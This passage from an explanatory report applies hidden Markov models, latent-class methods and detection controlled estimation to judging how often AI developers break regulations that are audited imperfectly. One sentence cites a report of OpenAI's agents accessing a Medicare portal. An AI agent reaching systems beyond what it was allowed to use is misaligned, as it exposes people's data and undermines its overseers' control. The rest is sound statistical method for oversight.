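The same alarm in month 1 gave a probability of only 26%. A proxy that is too weak to be conclusive soon after a clean audit can therefore justify a new audit a year later.

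An analyst has to distinguish a proxy that raises no alarm from one that is missing. A month without an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which is weak evidence of compliance, but this evidence accumulates. If someone checks the proxy every month for a year and it never raises an alarm, the probability of violation stays near 5%, whereas it would climb to 19.9% without the proxy. An alarm in month 12 after eleven silent months would raise it only to 24.2%. Records of indirect evidence should therefore include the months when somebody looked and found nothing. This calculation treats each silent month as independent evidence, so it would be much too reassuring if the proxy kept missing the violation for the same reason.

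Before the alarm, the estimate of 19.9% for month 12 covered that month alone. The chance that the developer had been in violation at any point from the audit through month 12 was 34.7%. To avoid violation throughout, the developer had to be compliant in month 0 and stay compliant through twelve transitions, which has a probability of 0.941 × 0.97¹², or 65.3%. A prosecutor concerned with past breaches would need the 34.7% figure, while a regulator deciding whether to restrict a model now would need the 19.9% figure.

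### How quickly an audit loses its value

The predict step pulls every estimate towards the long-run probability, whether the last audit was good or bad. Collecting the terms in *p*ₜ₋₁ gives

*q*ₜ = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *p*ₜ₋₁.

The long-run probability, π, is the value that this step leaves unchanged. Solving π = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × π gives π = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.03/0.13, or 23.1%. Subtracting the equation for π from the predict step leaves

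*q*ₜ − π = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (*p*ₜ₋₁ − π).

In the example, 1 − *a* − *b* is 0.87, so the distance between the estimate and the long-run value shrinks by 13% in each month without evidence. After *k* such months, the distance is 0.87ᵏ times what it was. Solving 0.87ᵏ = 0.5 gives *k* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.87, so the distance halves about every five months. The estimate was 17.1 percentage points below the long-run value after the clean audit, and 3.2 points below it twelve months later.

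The effect of an adverse audit fades at the same rate. A finding of violation in month 0 would raise the probability to 82.8%, and a year without evidence would bring it down to 34.3%. This is plausible only if developers return to compliance at the rate used in the model. A company that has just received an adverse finding would probably fix the problem sooner than one that nobody has caught, so a more realistic model would have a higher *b* after such a finding.

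The half-life depends on the sum of *a* and *b*, whereas the long-run probability depends on their ratio. If both were ten times smaller, at 0.003 and 0.01, the developer would still be in violation 23.1% of the time, but each period of violation or compliance would last ten times as long. The half-life would be about 53 months, and a year after a clean audit the probability of violation would be only 8.4%. A regulator therefore cannot decide how often to audit from the base rate alone. It also needs to know how quickly developers move in and out of compliance, which takes repeated observations of the same companies.

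### Revising earlier months

A later audit also provides evidence about the months before it. Estimating the current state from the evidence so far is called filtering, and revising a past estimate with later evidence is called smoothing. Regulators need smoothing to estimate how long a violation lasted.

Suppose the alarm in month 12 prompts an audit in month 13. The predict step lowers the probability of violation from 49.8% to 46.3%, and the audit then finds a violation, which raises the probability to 93.2%. A developer in violation in month 13 was probably also in violation in month 12, because only 3% of compliant developers enter violation in any month.

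The calculation runs backwards from the latest month. Let *B*ₜ(V) be the probability of all the evidence after month *t* if the developer was in violation in month *t*, and *B*ₜ(C) the same probability if it was compliant. Both equal 1 in the final month, since no evidence follows it. For earlier months,

*B*ₜ(V) = (1 − *b*) × *e*ₜ₊₁(V) × *B*ₜ₊₁(V) + *b* × *e*ₜ₊₁(C) × *B*ₜ₊₁(C),

*B*ₜ(C) = *a* × *e*ₜ₊₁(V) × *B*ₜ₊₁(V) + (1 − *a*) × *e*ₜ₊₁(C) × *B*ₜ₊₁(C).

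For month 12 these come to 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.725 and 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0725. Their ratio, 10, is a likelihood ratio, so it multiplies the odds for month 12 and raises the probability from 49.8% to 90.8%. This is lower than the audit's own ratio of 16 because the audit is weaker evidence about the month before.

| Month | Estimate at the time | Likelihood ratio of later evidence | Revised estimate |
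|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9% | 1.9 | 10.6% |
| 6 | 15.6% | 3.8 | 41.2% |
| 8 | 17.5% | 5.6 | 54.3% |
| 12 | 49.8% | 10 | 90.8% |
| 13 | 93.2% | 1 | 93.2% |

The revised estimate passes 50% between months 7 and 8, so the violation had more likely than not begun by month 8. The probability that the audit in month 0 missed a violation has also risen, from 5.9% to 10.6%. If the audit in month 13 had found nothing, the estimate for month 12 would have fallen to 22.7%, and the alarm would seem more likely to be false.

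When evidence arrives late, as the report of OpenAI's agents accessing the Medicare portal did, the analyst must also rerun the recursion from the month the evidence describes. If the alarm that arrived in month 12 had concerned month 9, it would have raised the estimate for month 9 from 18.2% to 47.1%. Three more predict steps would then have produced an estimate of 38.9% for month 12. Treating the alarm as evidence about month 12 would have given 49.8%.

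### When the absence of an audit is informative

The model can safely skip the update in a month without an audit only if the absence of an audit provides no further evidence about compliance. Statisticians call the reason data are missing "ignorable" when they can leave that reason out of the calculation without biasing the result.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models When the Locations of Missing Observations are Unknown* (2022) describes the simplest case, in which an observation has the same chance of being missing in every hidden state. A fixed annual audit would meet this condition, but an audit that the developer commissions might not. Suppose developers commission an audit in 10% of the months when they are compliant but in only 2% of the months when they are in violation. A month without an audit then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.90, or 1.09. Twelve such months would raise the probability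 of violation from the same 5.9% to 28.9%, instead of 19.9%.

Audits do not need to follow a fixed calendar, though. Jackson's *Multi-state modelling with R*, a manual for software that models the progress of diseases, describes four ways of scheduling a patient's visits. Visits can happen at fixed intervals, at random, on dates a doctor chooses based on the patient's current condition (sooner for sicker patients), or when the patient feels ill. According to work by Grüger and colleagues that the manual summarises, only in the last case does the timing itself carry information that the analyst must model.

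An auditor who returns sooner after a bad result does not bias the estimate as long as the model includes that result. A developer that chooses when to commission an audit can bias it, because the developer has a reason to avoid an audit when something is wrong. A regulator who investigates because of a confidential tip can also bias the estimate if the model leaves out the tip.

*Bayesian Nonhomogeneous hidden Markov models to leverage routine in physical activity monitoring* (Cantoni, Rauschendorfer and colleagues, 2025) formally derives the condition under which an analyst using a model with hidden states can ignore why data are missing. The data came from wristbands that young cancer patients wore during treatment and took off at times that might depend on how active they were. Given the recorded data, the gaps must be independent of both the missing readings and the hidden states. Independence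 from the missing readings alone is not enough, because if inactive patients tend to remove the wristband, the gaps still reveal something about their activity.

In a standard hidden Markov model, the transition probabilities don't depend on outside information that might explain the gaps. Cantoni and colleagues therefore made them depend on the time of day, which affected both the patients' activity and their use of the wristband. For an AI developer, the model could use the date of a major release in the same way, since a release might prompt an audit and create new ways to break a rule. If a release doubled the chance of entering violation to 0.06, the predicted probability one month after the clean audit would be 11.0% instead of 8.2%.

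Such adjustments help only when the analyst has recorded whatever explains the gaps. *Hidden Markov models for alcoholism treatment trial data* (2010) assumes that missing reports are independent of the hidden drinking states, given the observed data, and leaves testing the effect of this assumption to later research. The alternative is to model the gaps, as *Hidden Markov Models for Multivariate Panel Data* (2024) does for studies in which participants miss observations or drop out for reasons related to what the researchers are measuring. Applying this to developers would require estimating how much a violation changes the chance of an audit.

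### Irregular dates, grades and groups of developers

Real audits do not arrive in neat monthly steps. A continuous-time model replaces the monthly probabilities with transition rates, which describe the risk of a change at each instant. The rates form a matrix *Q*, and the transition probabilities over any interval *t* are the matrix exponential P(*t*) = exp(*tQ*). For two states this reduces to the same decay as before. If *p* is the probability of violation at the start of the interval, the probability at its end is

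π + (*p* − π) × exp(−(α + β)*t*),

where α is the rate of entering violation and β the rate of leaving it. Monthly probabilities of 0.03 and 0.10 correspond to rates of about 0.032 and 0.107 a month. The rates are slightly higher because a developer can enter and leave violation within the same month, which a monthly model doesn't record. Four and a half months after the clean audit, the formula gives a 13.9% probability of violation.

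Medical researchers have used such models for diseases that they can check only occasionally and with error. *User guide to nhm*, a manual for related software, cites a 2003 paper by Jackson and colleagues as the seminal work on Markov models with misclassification, in which the test can report the wrong state. Jackson illustrates the method with 622 heart-transplant patients, whom doctors examined about once a year for a disease of the arteries. These examinations resemble an annual audit with imperfect sensitivity and specificity. On 44 occasions, a patient seemed free of the disease at one examination and had a moderate or severe case at the next. The model allowed no direct jump between these stages, so it treated the patient as having passed through the mild stage between the two examinations.

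The same approach can handle several grades of compliance, such as full compliance, a minor breach and a serious breach. Three states allow six kinds of transition instead of two, which makes the model harder to estimate from a few audits. An analyst can reduce the number to four by allowing moves only between neighbouring grades, and can restrict audit errors in the same way. *Misclassification multi-state models in msmbayes* documents software in which the user supplies a table stating which true states the test can mistake for which others. For an Illinois audit, the analyst could assume that the auditor is likely to pass a minor breach and very unlikely to pass a serious one.

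If compliance is a continuous score, the Kalman filter performs the same predict and update steps. It keeps an estimate of the score and a measure of its uncertainty. When a new reading arrives, the filter moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (reading − prediction),

where *K* is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the audit's error. Suppose the model predicts a score of 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and an audit with a standard error of 5 gives a reading of 60. Then *K* is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, and the new estimate is 62 with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the score drifts back towards a long-run average of 70 by a factor of 0.87 a month, and its long-run standard deviation is 10, then after a year without evidence the estimate is 68.5 and the standard deviation is 9.9. The Kalman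 filter is exact when changes and errors are linear and follow a normal distribution. Yes-or-no alarms and scores with hard limits do not fit that description well, so analysts would need an approximation such as a particle filter, which tracks many simulated histories and gives more weight to those that match the evidence.

The model can also be extended to account for how long a violation has already lasted. In the basic model, a violation has a 10% chance of ending next month whether it began last week or two years ago, so about 8% of violations would last more than two years. In practice, a company might correct most mistakes quickly but leave a few in place for years, perhaps because fixing them would delay a product. A hidden semi-Markov model lets the chance of a violation ending depend on the time since it began. A simpler version divides violations into "recent" and "entrenched"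 states with different chances of ending. Both models make old evidence more useful when violations tend to become entrenched, but they add quantities that an annual audit can hardly measure.

Finally, a hierarchical model can pool evidence from several developers. It gives each company its own transition probabilities but assumes that they come from a common distribution. Suppose the other developers' records carry as much weight as 100 months of compliance with three entries into violation, and a new developer enters violation twice in 24 compliant months. Based on its own record alone, the new developer's estimated monthly risk is 2/24, or 8.3%, while the combined estimate is (3 + 2)/(100 + 24), or 4.0%. As its own record grows, the other developers' records affect the estimate less. Pooling helps when companies are broadly similar but misleads when one of them is very different. With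 only a handful of frontier developers, it is hard to tell whether they are similar enough.

### The model's assumptions

The basic two-state model depends on five assumptions. In the formulas, *x* stands for states, *y* for evidence, *d* for the record of which months had audits, *z* for recorded outside information such as release dates, and θ for all the model's unknown quantities.

1. Markov property: P(*x*ₜ | *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ₋₁) = P(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁). The chance of being in violation this month depends on last month's state, and the earlier history adds nothing.

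2. Stationarity: P(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋₁) and P(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ) are the same for every *t*. The chances of entering and leaving violation stay constant, as do the error rates of audits and proxies, although *User guide to nhm* warns that constant transition rates are often implausible even for diseases.

3. Conditional independence: P(*y*₀, …, *y*ₜ | *x*₀, …, *x*ₜ) = P(*y*₀ | *x*₀) × … × P(*y*ₜ | *x*ₜ), and within each month the probabilities of the audit result and the proxy also multiply. Once the state is known, an error in one piece of evidence does not make an error in another more likely.

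4. Ignorable audit timing: P(*d* | *x*, *y*, *z*) = P(*d* | *y*ₒ, *z*), where *y*ₒ is the part of the evidence that the analyst has. The timing of audits may depend on earlier results and on recorded events, but it must reveal nothing more about the hidden state or about what a missing audit would have found.

5. Known or learnable error rates: either θ is known, or θ ≠ θ′ implies P(*y* | θ) ≠ P(*y* | θ′). The analyst must have the transition probabilities and error rates from elsewhere or be able to recover them from enough data, because a proxy with a false-alarm rate of 0.2 instead of 0.1 would have raised the estimate in month 12 to 33.1%, not 49.8%.

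## How can error rates be learned when the truth is seldom seen?

The calculations so far took the error rates of audits and proxies as known. Measuring them directly would require knowing which developers were in violation. Medical researchers have the same problem with diseases that no test detects perfectly. One solution is to give the same people several tests, then estimate the base rate and error rates together from how often the tests agree.

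This can work only if the unknown quantities are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of the kind available would leave just one possible value for each.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose an analyst checks one proxy at a large number of companies. The result is a single frequency, the share of companies with an alarm, but it depends on three unknowns: the base rate π, the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*. The alarm rate is

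*r* = π*s* + (1 − π)(1 − *c*).

An alarm rate of 17% could come from a perfect proxy and a base rate of 17%. It could also come from a base rate of 10% with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, or from a base rate of 50% with a sensitivity of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04. Checking more companies would measure the 17% more precisely without ruling out any of these explanations.

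If somebody has already measured the proxy's error rates, the equation has one unknown left. Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) warns against using the raw frequency of positive tests and gives the correction:

π = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

For the proxy in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.9, an alarm rate of 16.9% gives an estimated base rate of 23%. An alarm rate of 8% would give an estimate of −7%, which is impossible. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, treat such a result as proof that the assumed error rates are wrong for that population, though chance could also produce it in a small sample.

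Each additional proxy adds two unknowns, its sensitivity and its specificity, but doubles the number of possible result patterns. Since the shares of all patterns add up to 100%, *R* proxies give 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies for estimating 2*R* + 1 unknowns.

| Proxies | Unknowns | Independent frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

With three proxies the numbers match. An invented sample of 1,000 companies shows how agreement reveals the error rates:

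| Proxies that raised an alarm | Companies |
|---|---|
| All three | 48 |
| First and second | 52 |
| First and third | 36 |
| Second and third | 20 |
| First only | 64 |
| Second only | 80 |
| Third only | 76 |
| None | 624 |

Let *d* = *s* + *c* − 1 for each proxy, which is how much more often it raises an alarm in violation than in compliance. If the proxies are conditionally independent, their alarms are correlated only because they respond to the same hidden state. The covariance of the first two is then π(1 − π)*d*₁*d*₂, and likewise for the other pairs. The corresponding three-way quantity, the average product of the three proxies' deviations from their own alarm rates, is *m* = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃. Dividing the square of *m* by the product of the three covariances removes every *d*:

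*m*² / (cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ × cov₂₃) = (1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)].

In the example, the covariances are 0.060, 0.048 and 0.032, and *m* is 0.014. The left side is therefore about 2.13, which gives a base rate of 20.5%. Substituting this back gives sensitivities of 0.79, 0.59 and 0.49 and false-alarm rates of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.10, without an audit of any company.

Having at least as many observed frequencies as unknowns is necessary but does not guarantee a unique answer. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites a counterexample by the statistician Leo Goodman, in which three hidden classes and four yes-or-no tests give 14 unknowns and 15 frequencies. The frequencies this model can produce vary in only 13 dimensions, so many sets of error rates produce the same frequencies.

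A theorem by Joseph Kruskal gives a sufficient condition for three tests. Write each test's probabilities as a matrix with one row for each hidden state. The matrix's Kruskal rank is the largest number *I* such that every set of *I* rows is linearly independent. If there are *r* states, all of which occur, the answer is unique apart from the names of the states when

*I*₁ + *I*₂ + *I*₃ ≥ 2*r* + 2.

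With two states, the ranks must sum to at least six and none can exceed two, so each of the three proxies must have different alarm probabilities in violation and in compliance. A proxy that is equally likely to raise an alarm in both states cannot count as one of the three.

### Two groups in place of a third test

Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without knowing the truth, if the researcher applies both in two populations with different base rates. The populations supply six independent frequencies, three each, and there are six unknowns: two base rates, two sensitivities and two specificities. The method requires the tests to be conditionally independent and each test to have the same error rates in both populations.

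Their example used two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the newer Tine test, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 people in a study at a sanatorium. The estimated base rates were 2.7% and 71.7%. The Mantoux test missed an estimated 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. Both tests had also been tried on 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, where the miss rates were similar, at 3.0% and 3.3%. That check was not fully independent, because it came from the same sanatorium study. It was still valuable, because a model with as many unknowns as frequencies can usually fit the data perfectly even when its assumptions are false.

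To apply the method to AI, an analyst might compare the large developers that SB 53 covers with smaller ones. The base rates would probably differ, but so would the error rates, since incident reports depend on how good a company's monitoring is. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population being tested.

They also warn that the method can perform very poorly when the base rates are similar. If the rates are equal, the second group repeats the first group's three frequencies and adds no information. Even when the two groups have dissimilar base rates, the method can need very large samples. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* simulated a trial of a cattle tuberculosis test in two such populations and found that 50,000 samples would measure a sensitivity of 70% to within about five percentage points.

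### Learning from agreement, step by step

Solving equations by hand becomes impractical when there are many proxies and some results are missing. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a more general method to recover patients' true responses from records that might contain errors. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls their model a workhorse of crowdsourcing, where researchers use it to combine labels from many fallible people.

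The method uses the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which starts with guesses for the base rate of violation and the error rates, then alternates between two steps. The expectation step uses the current rates to calculate each company's probability of violation. The maximisation step recalculates the rates, counting each company as partly a violator and partly compliant in proportion to that probability. The algorithm stops when the estimates no longer change.

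For the 1,000 companies above, suppose the starting guess is a base rate of 20%, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 for all three proxies. A company with exactly two alarms has a probability of violation of

0.2 × 0.7² × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1² × 0.9) = 80%.

The maximisation step counts this company as 0.8 of a violator and 0.2 of a compliant company. The fractions add up to 176 violators, and the first proxy raised an alarm for 129 of them, so its new sensitivity is 129/176, or 0.73. The other two sensitivities fall to 0.67 and 0.60. The first proxy's estimate rises because the other two confirm its alarms more often. Further rounds move the estimates towards 0.79, 0.59 and 0.49, the values from the direct calculation.

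Small changes to the algorithm matter when violations are rare. *SkillAggregation* (2024) combines yes-or-no judgements by language models, using a version that omits the base rate and so treats both answers as equally common. With the same starting error rates, this version would give a company with one alarm a 44% probability of violation, compared with 16% when the base rate is included.

Expectation-maximisation can also stop at an answer that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), nobody understood in 1979 when the algorithm would converge or whether the model was identifiable. Later researchers proved identifiability using three-way agreement, the kind of information that *m* contains.

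### Which group is in violation?

The equation for the base rate has a second solution, 79.5%. Under this solution, the 20.5% of companies that trigger most alarms are the compliant ones, and the first proxy has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.79. Both solutions fit the data equally well, because agreement among the proxies can separate companies into two groups without showing which group is breaking the rule, a problem statisticians call label swapping.

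Hui and Walter ruled out the mirror-image solution by requiring the standard test to be better than chance. For Dawid and Skene's model, *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) started the algorithm by assuming that most labels were correct. This avoided label swapping and fitted held-out data better than the best of 30 random starts.

One trusted audit can also show which solution is right. In the example, a company with three alarms has a 99.2% probability of violation under the sensible solution and 0.8% under its mirror image. If a perfect audit of that company finds a violation, the result favours the sensible solution by 130 to 1. If the audit has the earlier error rates, a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95, the same finding favours it by 14 to 1.

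### How repeated observations help

In a hidden Markov model, repeated readings of one proxy can replace three different proxies. For example, the March, April and May readings are conditionally independent given April's state, so they can serve as three proxies for that state.

The two-state model has four unknowns: the chance of entering violation, the chance of leaving it, and the proxy's sensitivity and specificity. Three consecutive monthly readings supply four independent quantities, enough to solve for these unknowns: the alarm rate and the frequencies of alarms in two successive months, alarms two months apart, and three alarms in a row.

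Allman and colleagues proved a general version of this result using Kruskal's theorem. For *r* hidden states and a signal with κ possible values, the distribution of 2*k* + 1 consecutive observations generically determines the transition and error rates, apart from label swapping, when the number of ways to choose κ − 1 items from *k* + κ − 1 is at least *r*. Two states and a yes-or-no signal require three observations. Three grades of compliance require five with a yes-or-no signal, but only three if the signal also has three grades. They assumed that the number of hidden states is known and that the transition and error rates are constant.

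"Generically" means that a parameter value drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception. In the two-state case, the method fails if the proxy is uninformative, or if *a* + *b* = 1, where *a* and *b* are the chances of entering and leaving violation. When *a* + *b* = 1, each month's state is independent of the last, so readings from neighbouring months provide no additional views of this month's state.

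A parameter value close to an exception is formally identifiable but can be too hard to estimate in practice. In the earlier example, alarms one month apart have a correlation of 0.099, and alarms two months apart have a correlation of 0.086. The persistence of the compliance state is estimated from the ratio of these correlations, 0.87. But the standard error of a correlation from *n* readings is roughly 1/√*n*, so it would take about 400 monthly readings, or more than 30 years for a single developer, for the first correlation to be twice its standard error. Measuring the small difference between the two correlations would take far longer. Allman and colleagues' theorem assumes that the analyst knows the exact distribution of the observations, so it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates from a few years of data.

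The usual fitting method is again expectation-maximisation, called the Baum–Welch algorithm in this setting. The expectation step uses forward and backward recursions to estimate the state in every month. The maximisation step then uses these estimates to update the model's parameters. For example, it recalculates the chance of entering violation as the expected number of entries divided by the expected number of compliant months, excluding the last month of data.

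### What a few audits add

Audits can supply the missing information more directly. A gold standard is a test that reveals the true state without error, and a partial gold standard is one applied to only some cases. Suppose a proxy raises an alarm at 169 of 1,000 companies. Perfect audits of 44 of the companies with alarms find 24 violations, and perfect audits of 60 of the companies without alarms find 10.

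The proxy detected 24 of the 34 violations found in audited companies, but this 71% overstates its sensitivity because the auditor selected a larger share of the companies with alarms. Scaling up the audit results to all companies in each group gives about 92 violations among the 169 companies with alarms and 138 among the other 831. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 92/230, or 40%. An auditor who visited only companies with alarms could not have calculated this, because all the missed violations are at companies without alarms.

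Albert and Dodd's 2008 method combines verified and unverified cases in one latent-state model. According to a summary by NIH, the American medical research agency, verifying even a small percentage of cases made the estimated error rates insensitive to assumptions about how the tests depend on one another. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, simulated studies of the parasitic disease schistosomiasis and found that such models fitted poorly when infection was rare. They concluded that partial gold-standard data were needed to reduce bias in that setting. This is relevant to AI developers if violations are rare. However, a small percentage of a medical study can be dozens of patients, while 5% of ten developers is less than one company.

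*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the labels of two language models, and used 400 human labels to set the starting values. Two sets of labels for one population are not enough to determine the models' error rates, so the results also depend on the human labels and on the study's prior assumption that the models were mostly right.

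Auditors also make mistakes, which can distort estimates of a proxy's accuracy. Suppose an analyst treats the audit from the earlier example as perfect and uses it to evaluate the proxy. When 23.1% of developers are in violation, the proxy's sensitivity appears to be 35% instead of 40%. When only 5% are in violation, it appears to be 24%, because more than half of the developers the audit finds in violation are then compliant, and the proxy flags few compliant developers.

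The alternative is to treat the audit like any other test, with its own unknown error rates. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that treating an imperfect test as a gold standard was much worse than wrongly assuming that the tests were conditionally independent. But an audit and one proxy in a single population again give only three frequencies from which to estimate five unknowns. The analyst then needs another independent test, such as an audit by a second team that does not know the first team's result. Detection controlled estimation, which Feinstein developed for inspection records, also estimates violation and detection together.

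### Ten clean audits

The number of frontier developers limits all these methods. Suppose auditors check ten developers and find no violations. If the audits are independent and detect every violation, the probability of this result is (1 − *v*)¹⁰, where *v* is the violation rate. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that gives it a probability of 5%:

(1 − *v*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9%.

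If the audits have a sensitivity of 0.8 and never make false findings, each is clean with probability 1 − 0.8*v*. The limit becomes 25.9%/0.8, or 32.4%. Ten clean audits in a row are therefore compatible with almost a third of such developers being in violation. Lower limits require many more clean results:

| To bring the upper limit down to | Clean audits needed, perfect detection | Clean audits needed, sensitivity 0.8 |
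|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |

Six companies signed the White House accord of September 2026. If auditors checked each of them once a year, 59 audits would take almost ten years. The results would also not be independent, because a company that complies this year is more likely than a violator to comply next year. In the slow-changing version of the earlier example, where the monthly chance of entering violation is 0.003 and the chance of leaving it is 0.01, the correlation between a company's states a year apart is 0.85. A second annual audit of the same company would then add little information about the long-run rate.

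These limits apply to the rate at which developers of this kind tend to be in violation, which matters for predicting next year. If the ten companies are the only ones that exist, clean results from ten perfect audits prove that none of them was in violation when checked. With a sensitivity of 0.8, the audits would miss a single violator 20% of the time and would miss both of two violators 4% of the time. After ten clean results, a regulator could therefore rule out two or more current violators at 95% confidence, but could not rule out exactly one.

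### Pooling and expert judgement

The 25.9% limit also assumes that all ten developers have the same violation rate. If each developer has its own rate, unrelated to the others, the analyst has only one clean audit from which to estimate each rate, and the 95% limit rises to 95%. A hierarchical model estimates how much the developers' rates differ and gives a limit between these two.

Auditing each company once doesn't show how much violation rates vary between companies. If every company is in violation 10% of the time, a randomly chosen company has a 10% chance of being in violation when it is audited. The chance is the same if one company in ten is always in violation and the rest never are. Only repeated audits of the same companies can distinguish these cases. Until those exist, the analyst has to assume how much to pool data across companies.

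Expert judgement can supply some of the missing information. The beta distribution is a convenient prior for the violation rate, and it works like a record of imaginary audits. A Beta(3, 7) prior has the weight of ten audits, three of which found a violation. If *n* audits make no errors and find no violations, a Beta(α, β) prior gives an average violation rate of α/(α + β + *n*).

| Prior | Average before | After 10 clean audits | After 100 clean audits |
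|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Sceptical, Beta(3, 7) | 30% | 15.0% | 2.7% |

After ten audits, the sceptic's estimate is still ten percentage points higher than the optimist's, because half the weight in each estimate comes from the prior. Lewis and Torgerson insist that an analyst must be able to justify an informative prior and not just guess. For AI developers, the analyst could justify a prior with audits from other industries, if they can show that those companies and auditors are similar enough.

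When a quantity is not identifiable, more data of the same kind may never remove the prior's influence. Atarmla's model of tax compliance separates how well people follow a rule from "drift", the gap between the rule as written and as applied. One period's data determine only the sum of the two. If the sum is 10 points below expectation, and the prior variances of compliance and drift are 4 and 1, the model attributes 8 points of the shortfall to compliance and 2 to drift. Reversing the variances would reverse the split, even with data on a million taxpayers. The average split would still depend on the prior with data from several periods, although Atarmla expects such data to separate compliance from drift. This is because adding a constant to compliance in every period and subtracting it from a fixed drift would leave the data unchanged.

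An analyst can show how much an estimate depends on the prior by publishing the prior beside the posterior, then repeating the calculation with one prior that an optimist would accept and one that a sceptic would. If the probability that a developer is in violation moves from 5% to 15%, the analyst should report that range. The analyst can also simulate data for ten, a hundred and a thousand developers and fit the model to each dataset. If the uncertainty about an error rate stops shrinking as the sample grows, the remaining uncertainty comes from the prior, and auditing more developers in the same way would not reduce it.

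## What has this approach found in other regulated fields?

Since the late 1980s, economists have estimated how many violations inspectors miss at nuclear plants and factories and in tax returns. Their usual method, detection controlled estimation, takes its name from a paper by Jonathan Feinstein (1990). It needs only one inspection of each firm because it estimates missed violations from differences between inspectors. Sports authorities use a different approach to infer doping from occasional blood tests.

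### How detection controlled estimation works

The simplest version has two equations. A firm is in violation if

*x*₁β₁ + ε₁ > 0,

and an inspector who visits a firm in violation detects it if

*x*₂β₂ + ε₂ > 0.

Here *x*₁ describes the firm, *x*₂ describes the inspector and the inspection, the βs are weights that the analyst estimates, and the εs stand for everything the records leave out. If each ε follows a standard normal distribution, the probability of violation is Φ(*x*₁β₁) and the sensitivity of the inspection is Φ(*x*₂β₂), where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If the two εs are also independent,

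P(finding) = Φ(*x*₁β₁) × Φ(*x*₂β₂),

P(clean inspection) = 1 − Φ(*x*₁β₁) × Φ(*x*₂β₂).

A clean inspection can mean that the firm complied or that the inspector missed a violation, and the second formula covers both cases. The model assumes that inspectors never report a violation that isn't there, so a finding can only mean that there was a violation and the inspector detected it. The likelihood of the whole record is the product of these probabilities over all inspections, and the analyst chooses the βs that maximize it.

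Suppose two inspectors visit similar firms, and one finds violations on 30% of visits and the other on 15%. The second inspector must be half as sensitive as the first. But the share of firms in violation could be 30%, if the first inspector misses nothing, or 50%, if the first inspector detects 60% of violations. Comparing the inspectors gives only their relative sensitivity, so the analyst needs other information to determine their absolute sensitivity.

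One solution is to include an inspector known to find every violation. Without one, the estimated rates of violation and detection depend on the assumed shape of the equations. Suppose the share of inspections with a finding rises with a firm's risk and levels off at 60% among the riskiest firms. Under the normal model, nearly all of those firms are in violation, so inspectors would be detecting about 60% of violations. But the share would also level off at 60% if only 75% of the riskiest firms were in violation and inspectors detected 80% of those violations.

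Variables that affect only violation or only detection help to separate the two. For instance, an inspector's experience can affect whether a violation is detected, but not whether the firm had already committed it. Without such variables, an analyst has to rely on the model's assumed mathematical form to divide the effect of a characteristic that could affect both, such as a firm's size.

### Nuclear plants and violations that persist

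American nuclear inspectors found 12,170 safety violations between fiscal years 1981 and 1986, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, Feinstein (1989) used more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections to model how often violations occurred between inspections. He extended the models to allow for violations that inspectors missed and violations that persisted until a later visit.

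Persistence matters because an old violation can look like a new one. In a simplified example, a plant has ten violations, an inspector detects each with 60% probability, and the plant fixes whatever the inspector finds. The first visit uncovers six on average and leaves four. If no new violations arise, the second uncovers 2.4 on average, which an analyst who ignored persistence would count as new. Accounting for persistence lets the analyst recover the detection probability from the decline, since 1 − 2.4/6 is 60%. In practice, new violations do arise, so the model also has to estimate their rate.

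Feinstein used the models to rank plants by their propensity to violate, to compare inspectors' detection rates, and to study how undetected violations related to abnormal occurrences, which are safety-significant events. The last use partly tests the estimates. If they are right and violations cause abnormal occurrences, plants estimated to have more undetected violations should also have more abnormal occurrences. This pattern would support the ranking of plants but would provide little evidence of the absolute number of undetected violations.

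Bizet, Bonev and Lévêque (2017), in *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety*, object that Feinstein's results depend crucially on strong assumptions about the distribution of unobserved factors, and that economic theory gives no reason to choose those assumptions. Their own study of French reactors relies on automatic shutdowns, which managers always detect and report because a shutdown changes the plant's electricity output. Managers must also report other safety incidents to the regulator, but they may fail to notice those or choose to conceal them.

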